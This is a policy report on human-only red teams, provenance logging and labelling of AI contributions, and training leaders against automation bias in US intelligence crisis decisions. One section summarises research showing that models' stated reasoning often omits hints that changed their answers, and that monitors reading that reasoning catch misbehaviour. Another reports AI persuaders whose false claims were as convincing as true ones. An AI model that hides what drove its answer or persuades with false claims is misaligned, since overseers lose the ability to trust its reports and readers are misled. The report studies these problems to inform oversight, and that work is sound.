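The team would write down its judgment by a fixed hour, before seeing any model output. One page would be enough to state the chance that Beijing fires on a convoy in the next two days, the reports the estimate depends on, and the evidence that would change it. A time stamp would keep anyone from quietly changing the estimate later to match the main assessment.

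That page would go to the leader unedited, beside the main assessment, and a member of the team would attend the meeting to answer questions.

### Three designs

Agencies could set up a permanent red cell that never uses AI, have ordinary analysts record their own judgments before seeing a model's, or run periodic exercises without AI.

| Design | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent AI-free red cell | An independent view in every crisis, from people who stay in practice | Takes scarce specialists, and colleagues may learn to ignore it |
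| Judgment recorded before model output | Cheap, and covers many analysts | Analysts may write something careless to get to the model's answer |
| Exercises with AI switched off | Show whether staff can still do the work | Provide no second opinion in a real crisis |

Some evidence on recording a judgment before seeing the AI's comes from a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who had to record a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a reading first therefore made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. Because an analyst may become too attached to the first judgment, someone else should compare the two judgments.

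The exercises would test whether people can still do the analysis without AI, which the other designs assume. If a team needed three days to produce what it once wrote in an afternoon, its agency would know not to count on having a human-only analysis in a short crisis.

An agency with few China specialists could reasonably start with recorded judgments and use a separate cell only for questions about war and nuclear weapons.

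### What earlier red teams achieved

Israel, the United States Congress and the CIA have all tried to institutionalise dissent, and their experience shows how a team without AI can fail.

In October 1973 Israeli military intelligence dismissed signs of an Egyptian and Syrian attack, largely because it assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israel's airfields. After the war it set up a small review department to argue against the prevailing assessment. Israelis know the department by an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "the opposite is more likely". Its officers can take their papers straight to the head of military intelligence, so an offended department chief cannot block them. The department still existed when Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. Its standing right to dissent did not guarantee that leaders would act on a warning, though one failure does not show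 that the department was useless, since nobody can count the mistakes it prevented.

The American exercise known as Team B had the opposite problem, because its dissent was influential and often wrong. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts reassess the Soviet Union using the agency's secret evidence. The best-known panel, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. The panel's members had largely held such views beforehand. When they found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, they suggested that the system might already be in service. Newspapers soon learned of the findings, and opponents of arms control used them for years. A Senate committee later criticised the panel for representing only part of the range of opinion.

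CIA director George Tenet created the agency's Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked it for ideas that would make senior officials uncomfortable. It wrote short, speculative papers, many of them about how the world might look to a foreign government. The Red Cell was operating in October 2002, when US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but it is unclear whether anyone had asked it to challenge that judgment.

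In 2011, analysts new to the case reviewed the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, and their review reached President Obama. The estimates he heard of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40% to 95%. Obama treated the odds as roughly even and ordered the raid. The review showed him how uncertain his advisers were, but it did not change his decision.

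These are case histories with no comparison group, so they cannot show how often red teams improve decisions, but they suggest that the choice of members matters at least as much as the tools. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth support this. Groups thought more originally when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A human-only team should therefore include people who actually doubt the main assessment, if there are any.

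### Do people do better with AI or without it?

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The losses were largest on tasks that involved a decision, and combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something.

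These results give only limited support to a human-only channel. If an agency cared only about average accuracy, the comparison with people alone would favour giving its analysts a model. The reason to have some analysts work without it is to catch errors that analysts using the same model might share, which the experiments did not measure. Most of the experiments also predate today's language models and used tasks with known answers, whereas nobody can say in advance whether a model or a China specialist will judge Beijing's intentions better.

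More recent work suggests that excluding language models has a bigger downside. In a 2025 study, Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions. Those assisted by a capable language model were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that offered no forecasts. Even a version of the assistant designed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen improved accuracy. But the participants were ordinary forecasters, and specialists with secret reports might gain less.

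### Persuasion by AI

Analysis written without AI also has to compete with AI-written text for the leader's attention. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, discussed British policy questions by text with members of the public. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, 4.6 points less than the AI did.

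Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when it had to write messages of about 55 words and wait about a minute and a half before replying. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

The difference seems to come from the number of factual claims. The AI made about 37 per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Knowing more about an issue protected people only a little.

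The AI's effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, but that would help little in a crisis that lasts a week. However, the researchers had told the AI to persuade, and its audience was paid survey participants, not ministers with staff to check the facts. An AI assistant that summarises reports in an office is not told to persuade, although it may become an advocate if an official asks it to make the case for an option.

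The results suggest giving the human-only team and the model equal page limits. If the team writes one page and the model's memo runs to eight, the memo may be more persuasive because it makes more claims. A rule limiting each paper to five main claims, each with its source, would be easier to check than a general warning about persuasive AI.

### Keeping the skills

People can work without AI only if they remain good at the work. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

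Learners face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%. When the researchers took it away, those students did 17% worse on an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, so how an agency designs its tools could matter as much as how often its staff use them.

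There is no comparable study of intelligence analysts. In the essay *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior US naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital systems that reward speed gradually make it harder to develop deep understanding or withhold judgment. He adds that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error, which would make it easy for managers to miss.

The CIA may face this problem within a few years. Defense One reported that Ellis, the agency's deputy director, expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Analysts who join now could reach senior posts without having drafted many key judgments themselves, and the agency would have to staff any AI-free cell from among them. A permanent cell could help by training junior analysts in rotation, though its own leaders would need to have learned the work before AI tools arrived.

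### When the evidence has already passed through a model

A team can avoid chatbots and still depend on AI, because models increasingly choose and process what analysts read. The CIA, for example, plans to introduce AI "coworkers", which Ellis wants in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). They are supposed to draft text, spot trends and help verify findings, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. If one assistant selects the reports, drafts the judgment and checks it, a mistake in the first step can pass through the other two.

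Semafor describes the agency's first AI-generated report as written without human involvement, while Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate it. Neither says what the report was about or who read it, so it is impossible to judge how much it mattered.

The agencies that supply the CIA with intelligence also use AI. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages. It lets analysts sort through millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant fraction, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. The same article says that some AI-generated products from imagery reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. A team that uses no AI itself could therefore still miss an intercept that the software had ranked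 too low.

The agencies cannot simply go back to having analysts read everything. The agency that analyses satellite imagery was taking in 70,000 new data points a second by 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*. David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, calls volume a perennial problem and hopes AI will get analysts "to the nuggets" faster (ExecutiveBiz, 2026).

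Staff could check part of the model's selection by reading a random sample of what it rejected. Suppose the model passes on 500 of 10,000 intercepts and rejects 9,500, 40 of which are important. An analyst who read 200 of the rejected messages at random would have about a 57% chance of finding at least one of the 40, and finding one would be a reason to look for more. If the model had rejected only one important message, the chance of finding it would be about 2%. Sampling can reveal a filter that keeps making the same kind of mistake, but it will usually miss a single crucial intercept, such as one about crews loading ammunition.

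The team could also gather information that has not passed through the filter, for example by calling the embassy in Beijing or talking to the officer who handles a human source. In a crisis, this would often be the most independent evidence available, but also the slowest to obtain and the easiest to overvalue.

The team's ability to find such sources depends partly on knowing which material a model has processed. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said that analysts had to be able to mark with certainty where information came from (Fortune, 2024). Labels on AI-processed material could help.

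Some officials want to merge the stages of intelligence work. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes replacing the traditional cycle with a system in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time and adapt to one another. This might give a leader fresher information, but it would leave no obvious point at which a human team could take an unprocessed report and work on it separately. An agency that wanted a human-only channel would have to build in that point from the start.

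### The case for AI red teams

Some people who worry about groupthink, including Chivvis and Kavanagh, see a language model as a useful addition to a red team. Linda Weissgold, who ran the CIA's analysis until 2023, expects war-gaming to be a "killer app" for the technology, according to Fortune. A model has no career to protect, can play the Chinese government at any hour, and will readily produce many objections. It may also point out things people miss, as GPT-4 did in the George Mason wargame.

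The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues lends this some support. In that analysis, people and AI combined best on creative tasks, and thinking of alternatives is closer to creating something than to deciding.

Some officials also think that caution has its own risks. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency "simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026). In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the intelligence agencies could become obsolete unless they change how they work. If China's analysts use models freely, a US agency that has its best specialists work without AI to keep their analysis independent may be slower and cover less.

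Models have weaknesses as dissenters, however. The simulated advisers in Lamparth's wargame almost never disagreed. A model told to object is playing devil's advocate, a kind of dissent that worked less well in Nemeth's experiments. If the model helped to write the assessment, it may also miss the same problems when asked to criticize it. An official can keep asking a model to try again until its objections are easier to answer, which is harder to do with a colleague.

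The two approaches conflict mainly because both take people's time. A human team could record its judgment first, and a model could then challenge both that judgment and the main assessment. This order keeps the team's judgment independent. If the team read the model's objections first, its judgment would no longer be independent, because people cannot easily forget an argument they have read.

### The legal duty to consider alternatives

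American law requires some dissent in intelligence, though it does not require people to produce it without AI. Section 1017 of U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004), passed after the failures over Iraq and the September 2001 attacks, requires the director of national intelligence to assign someone to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis, or red-teaming, where appropriate. Section 1019 creates a separate reviewer, who may not help produce the finished work. According to the U.S. Code, the reviewer checks whether finished products include alternative analyses "where appropriate" and surveys intelligence staff every year about objectivity. National intelligence estimates, the agencies' most formal joint assessments, must include individual agencies' alternative views.

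These duties are law, so the change from NSM-25 to NSPM-11 did not affect them. But "where appropriate" leaves agencies considerable discretion, and Congress wrote the provisions long before language models could draft an assessment. An agency could probably comply by asking a model for the alternative analysis. The Cipher Brief's essay on tradecraft warns that the standards adopted after 2001 may turn into a bureaucratic performance. A model that can write an "alternative views" paragraph in seconds would make that performance easier.

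NSPM-11's public text does not require analysis without AI. Gillibrand's bill would require fallback procedures for some systems, which might lead agencies to practise working by hand, but it would not give leaders a separate human judgment. Israel's review department has a duty to disagree, but no publicly known rule requires it to avoid AI. Classified rules could differ in either country.

The United States could create a human-only channel without a new statute. Section 1017 leaves the method of alternative analysis to the director of national intelligence, who could order people to analyze certain questions, such as whether an adversary is about to use force, without using a model and before reading a model's answer. A later director could cancel the order just as easily.

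## Logging, records and labels for AI contributions

An agency can enforce an order to analyse a question without AI only if it can tell which text came from a model. This requires provenance, a record of where each statement came from and whether a model produced or altered it. A directive requires US intelligence agencies to tell recipients when AI has substantially influenced what they receive. But the directive has broad exceptions, part of its basis has been rescinded, and it does not clearly cover the last summary a president reads.

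### A log, a record and a label

A log lets investigators reconstruct what happened. Software can write it while staff work, and it may go unread unless something goes wrong. A record is material the law requires the government to keep as evidence of what it did. A label is a warning that lets readers question a claim before they rely on it. It might read: "A model drafted this paragraph from forty reports, and nobody has checked it against them."

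An agency can do one of these jobs well and neglect the others. For example, it can log every use of a model but leave a memo unlabeled, so the president reading it can't tell that a model wrote part of it. It can also archive the full memo without recording that a model was involved.

### Tracing one sentence

Suppose that during a blockade of Taiwan the president reads, "Chinese warships will probably turn back if the convoy holds its course." The president sends the convoy, and the warships open fire. To find out where the sentence came from, an investigator would need eight things.

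| What the agency must store | In this example | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Why are the ships likely to turn back?" | The question assumed its answer |
| Hidden instructions | A standing order to answer in under 50 words | Whether a length limit squeezed out detail |
| Retrieved documents | The 12 reports, out of 40, that the system's search found | Whether the model saw the intercept about ammunition |
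| Model version | The exact version, not only the product's name | Whether a recent update had changed its answers |
| Settings | A temperature of 1 | How much the answer might have varied |
| Output | "The ships may turn back, though one crew is loading ammunition." | What the model wrote |
| Human edits | An officer cut the ammunition and changed "may" to "will probably" | Where the error entered |
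| Approver | A colonel who signed 90 seconds after opening the draft | How much checking was possible |

Here the model included the warning and a person removed it. An investigator with only the prompt and the finished memo would probably blame the model. With the log Solomon proposes, which records the prompt, the output and a short justification, the investigator could find the edit, but not the skipped reports or the length limit. If another model had ranked the intercepts earlier, the log would need to include that ranking too, because a report ranked low might never have been among the forty.

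Storage is a minor problem. Forty reports of five pages each come to about 100,000 words, which is less than a megabyte of plain text.

### How the trail breaks

An investigator may be unable to repeat the original query on the same model, because suppliers update and retire commercial models, sometimes without changing the product name. NSPM-11's limit on unapproved changes should make versions more stable, but its public text does not require agencies to keep old versions.

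The same model may answer the same prompt differently each time, as often happened between runs in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully prevent this. In 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They varied because the server processed requests in groups, and the size of each group slightly changed the arithmetic. He removed the variation by rewriting some of the software, which made the model run more slowly. Without such changes, an agency has to store the original answer, because later runs can only show what the model usually writes.

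Moving text between networks separates it from its log. If an officer asks GenAI.mil about Taiwan's ports and retypes the answer into a secret memo, the log stays on the unclassified network. Files that move electronically can lose their history too, because security software between networks often strips hidden data that might conceal secrets or malicious code. A short reference number beside the sentence would still link it to the log, provided officers copied the number too.

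Spoken briefings leave even less of a record. A briefer who has read a labelled paper may tell the president, "We expect the ships to turn back." The minutes might then record the president's order but not that a model supplied the prediction. For the minutes to show this, the briefer would have to mention the model and the note-taker would have to write it down.

A label that does reach the reader may have the wrong effect. In 2024 Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. A minister might react differently from members of the public reading news, but the result is still a reason for labels to describe what the model did and what a person checked. A bare "AI-assisted"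 label doesn't help the reader tell good claims from bad ones, and it could even mislead in the convoy example, where the officer's edit caused the error.

### Why a model's explanation is not a log

If a model's explanation of its answer is kept as a record, it may not match the calculation that determined the answer, because the model produces the explanation as it produces any other text. The same is true of the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer.

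In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

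That year, other Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

In Touchent's 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched far more often when told to write its analysis in English than in Japanese, so the written reasoning seems to affect the answer. But someone reading a single English transcript would find arguments about strategy and probably no sign that the language had mattered.

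The reasoning is still useful despite these results. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that monitors that could read a model's reasoning caught more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. An agency should log the reasoning if it can get it, though some suppliers give customers only a summary. If the reasoning cites an intercept as a basis for the answer, investigators can then run the question many times without the intercept and see whether the answers change. This test requires a log that identifies the documents, the model version and the settings.

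### What the Federal Records Act requires

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions, including substantive decisions that officials reach orally. On 21 August 2026, the National Archives explained how the act applies to AI in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Using AI does not in itself create a record. Whether a prompt or output is a record depends on what staff do with it, for example whether they circulate it or rely on it in a decision.

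The finished convoy memo would be a record. The prompt and output behind it might also be records if the agency captured them, but they would probably be "intermediary" records, meaning material used to create a later record. Agencies are allowed to destroy these as soon as the later record exists, so the officer could finish the memo and lawfully delete the only evidence that the model had mentioned the ammunition.

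The guidance leaves other gaps for an investigator. The National Archives does not normally count commercial products such as Gemini and ChatGPT as records, so records law would not oblige an agency to preserve the model. Text that stays on a supplier's platform is not necessarily in the agency's legal possession. An audit trail, the log of a user's queries and results, becomes a record if the agency captures it for an investigation, but someone may have deleted it by then. Agencies can choose to keep more, and they could forbid early deletion for crisis work.

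Australian agencies have more discretion. Under the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, they weigh the risk when deciding which outputs, prompts, inputs and sources to keep. A memo about sending warships past a blockade would clearly be high-risk. According to the guidance, AI systems also generally lack the functions of a proper recordkeeping system, so an agency that relies on a chatbot's saved history may lose records it needs.

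### Intelligence standards on sources and AI

US intelligence agencies are stricter about sources than most of the government. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces their current standards to the same 2004 reform act that requires alternative analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets these standards in numbered directives.

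Under ODNI's *ICD 203*, analysts should identify the sources and methods behind their judgments. ODNI's ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote whenever a product directly cites a source. These rules help staff trace a claim to an intercept, but an accurate endnote can still omit a model's part in the work. For example, an analyst might cite the intercept correctly after reading only the model's summary of it.

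Another standard, from December 2024, covers public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that it sets out how to cite such material, including AI-powered services, and MeriTalk reports that it extends to generative tools. Babel Street, which sells data services, has its own sample citation that names the AI platform and quotes the prompt. A note like that would give a reader far more information than "AI-assisted". However, the standard does not cover a model that summarises secret cables.

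ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as ICD 505, comes closest to imposing a duty to warn the reader. It requires agencies to inform recipients, "such as through a watermark", when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. The 2024 Framework's rule was narrower, covering only analysis based "solely" on AI. ICD 505 should cover a draft that a model wrote and an analyst polished. It should also have covered the CIA's first AI-generated report, though it is unclear whether that report carried a notice.

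Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. The duty does not apply to free public chatbots that an agency has not modified. The directive binds the intelligence agencies, so a National Security Council staff member who merges their papers has no clear duty to repeat their labels.

The directive's legal position is also uncertain. ODNI signed it on 17 January 2025, and the Trump administration then made what it called technical amendments. But the directive's risk rules are based on NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework, which are no longer in force. The labelling duty may have survived, because the directive also cites statutes and an older executive order as its authority. It is unclear whether ODNI has amended the directive since June 2026.

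Other parts of ODNI's directive would help an investigator. Agencies must be able to audit their AI, register their models centrally and keep data traceable between inputs and outputs as far as practicable. They must also give 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. Some of this is also required by a statute, which NSPM-11 could not repeal. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, the law requires intelligence AI policies to cover audit documentation and the tracking of linked systems when models change.

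### The dispute over presidential records

The Presidential Records Act of 1978, passed after the Watergate scandal, made White House papers public property. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the act is unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*.

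The White House counsel, David Warrington, then issued replacement guidance to the president's staff that addressed preserving only emails and text messages (Polantz and Sneed, 2026, *Judge halts White House’s rollback of presidential records-retention policies*). The guidance therefore probably left out staff members' exchanges with language models.

On 20 May Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to follow the Presidential Records Act while the case continues. His order covers the National Security Council but not the president or vice president, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. Bates saw a substantial risk to records on personal devices, those the president or vice president creates and those the president discards, according to Law & Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records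 Act*. If a president asked a chatbot on a personal phone whether Beijing was bluffing, the order would not require the president to keep the answer.

A federal appeals court heard the case on 16 October. *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the judges pressed the administration's lawyer to say where a president's authority over these papers ends. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it upholds the act, the White House will have to preserve its papers, but it still won't have to disclose which parts a model wrote.

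### The bills and the reporting of incidents

The Senate committee's pending draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act would require the systems it covers to keep records of "target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association. Adam Schiff's bill would require the Pentagon to record decision-making and target selection so that officials can review them after an engagement, according to MeriTalk. Both provisions concern weapons and targeting, so neither would clearly cover the convoy memo. Pentagon programmers, however, must already record which model and version wrote their code.

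Recording a weapon system's "logic" could mislead reviewers if the system includes a language model. The model's stated reasoning would be the easiest thing to store, and reviewers might mistake it for the real cause of a strike. Storing the sensor data and the exact version of the system as well would be safer, because reviewers could then rerun the decision.

The incident repository in the Senate text would also cover near misses. In written advice, a near miss might occur when an editor notices that the reference to ammunition has disappeared from a memo and restores it before the memo goes out.

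A repository works only if people are willing to report such mistakes. The Marine Corps makes users accountable for whatever they produce with GenAI.mil, so an officer who reports a mistake may be admitting their own. American aviation addressed this problem by having pilots report to NASA, which does not punish them and has collected their reports since 1976. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Schiff's bill includes confidential and anonymous channels for staff to report AI misuse or safety concerns, which could serve a similar purpose. ICD 505 already requires intelligence agencies to have procedures for reporting misuse and responding to inaccurate output, but it does not promise leniency.

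### Secrecy, candour and time

A complete log of a crisis would gather the intercepts, the officials' questions and the options they considered in one place. A spy who copied it could learn which Chinese threats worried the president most. Agencies could limit the damage by storing references to documents instead of copies. A digital fingerprint of each document, a short code calculated from its text, would reveal any later change. Agencies could also require two people to open the log together. Deleting entries early would reduce the remaining risk, but might destroy evidence of an error before anyone suspected one.

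Secrecy is a weaker objection to labels. If a reader is already cleared to see an intercept, a note that a model summarised it reveals little more that an enemy could use. The exception in ICD 505 makes sense when the notice would reveal a secret capability, but an agency could also use it to avoid awkward questions.

The administration argues in the records case that keeping everything burdens the White House and could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). Keeping prompts could also discourage candor. An official might not ask a model how the president's plan could fail if rivals might later read the question. Or the official might ask on a personal phone, leaving the agency with no log and possibly sending secrets to a company's servers.

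The usual reply to concerns about candour is that the government can keep a document without publishing it. In November 2026 the Justice Department refused to release its legal analysis of the jet that Qatar gave the president, citing the privilege for confidential advice to a president, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. Withholding records protects candour, but a log might then be no use to anyone outside the executive branch for years.

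Some critics of the records act accept a duty to preserve records. Michael Edney, who worked for George W. Bush's National Security Council, told NPR that Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation law. He objects to the act's automatic access for Congress and its presumption of public disclosure. John Bellinger, the council's legal adviser under Bush, defends the act on practical grounds. He and his colleagues sometimes requested President Clinton's papers to find out what Clinton and foreign leaders had said to one another. American Oversight, one of the groups that sued, reports in *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) that other national security veterans filed a brief supporting the act. A later president who inherited a promise to Taiwan would similarly need to know whether it rested on a model's prediction.

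Labels take more staff time than logs. Software can save prompts, versions and settings automatically, but only a person can confirm which sentences someone has checked, and staff can't realistically do that for every line of a memo written overnight in a crisis. An agency could require detailed labels only for claims about an adversary's intentions and for recommendations to use or threaten force, and let the drafting software label the rest. If it required detailed labels everywhere, staff would probably mark every page "AI-assisted" to be safe, and readers would soon stop noticing the labels.

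## Training leaders in the limits of models

A label marking a paragraph as model-written is useful only if the reader knows what to ask next. Training is meant to teach this. In some experiments it made people less likely to follow a machine's bad advice, but in others it had no effect. None of the experiments below tested national leaders in a real crisis. NSPM-11 orders a training curriculum for national security staff but does not explicitly require presidents, cabinet members or their deputies to take it.

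### Operators, analysts and leaders

A leader reads a page or hears a briefing and may never use the model, so lessons in writing prompts would mostly be wasted. By contrast, an operator works with one system all day and needs to know how it fails, and an analyst has to check a model's draft against the original reports.

| Who | What they must be able to do | How to test them |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Recognise the system's usual failures, take over by hand and report faults | Feed the system bad data in a drill |
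| Analysts | Trace each claim to a report, look for what the model left out and ask the question in other ways | Plant an error or omission in a draft |
| Leaders and their deputies | Ask what material the model had, whether its answer changes with the wording, and what other evidence exists | Put a flawed memo into a crisis exercise |

Suppose again that a memo tells the president that Chinese warships will probably turn back if a convoy holds its course. The president could ask what material the model had, and might learn that it used only 12 of the 40 available reports. Staff could then ask the model what would make the ships stay. If it now predicts that they will stay, the first answer depended on how the question was asked. Finally, the president could ask what supports the prediction apart from the model. An embassy cable would count if the model had not already used it, but a second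 agency's agreement would not count if that agency had relied on the same model.

Staff could not answer these questions in a ten-minute meeting unless they had prepared, so analysts need to learn which questions to expect.

The groups also differ greatly in size. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users in the department before it launched, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Training that many people has to rely mostly on standard courses, but the officials who advise a president in a crisis are few enough to train individually.

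### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

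Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The estimate for people with the most background is also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

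People who had heard and read the least about AI changed their answers 19% of the time. The rate peaked at 29% among people with intermediate exposure and was 22% among those with the most. By contrast, the rate fell with factual knowledge of AI, from 22% among those who knew the least to 16% among those who knew the most. A short briefing might give a leader more familiarity than knowledge, and so make them more willing to defer to a model. However, the researchers did not teach anyone about AI, and people who already knew more may have differed in other ways.

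In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where a careful look could reveal the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, AI background, beliefs about AI and practice scores.

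The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but acknowledges it cannot prove this. Background in AI had no significant effect on these errors. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have little reason to reject bad advice. The practice score is also only a rough measure of skill because it comes from five rounds.

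Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told that it was still in training. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-judged trust. In the experiment, though, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A leader who learns to trust tested systems also has to ask whether the tests resembled the present crisis.

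The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure seems to include people who kept an answer the AI had agreed with, so it is weak evidence that the groups distrusted the AI.

### Shootdowns in 2003 and 1988

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe units that relied on the automatic settings by default, and a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms.

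In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes trusted a machine too little when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry gave a less clear-cut account. It found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. Training that only taught the crew to distrust machines would not have helped them.

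### What training has changed

The aircraft experiments could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not alert them. A summary that omits an important report can cause such an error, because nothing prompts the reader to look for the report. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of events, while students with one responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag.

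The same researchers reported in 2000 that training students about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice but did not help them notice what the aid had missed. This is discouraging for leaders, who mostly see finished summaries. In 2001, Mosier and colleagues tested similar training on professional pilots, along with on-screen prompts to verify the automation, and neither had a detectable effect.

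Practice with a failing system looks more promising than warnings alone. In 2008 Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might fail, though their checks were still incomplete.

In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The course did not protect them from bad advice, though the trial had no untrained group and so cannot show whether the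 training helped.

Procedures that make people think before accepting an answer can also help. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues had some participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice or ask for it. These steps reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But participants liked them least, and presidents can drop procedures they dislike.

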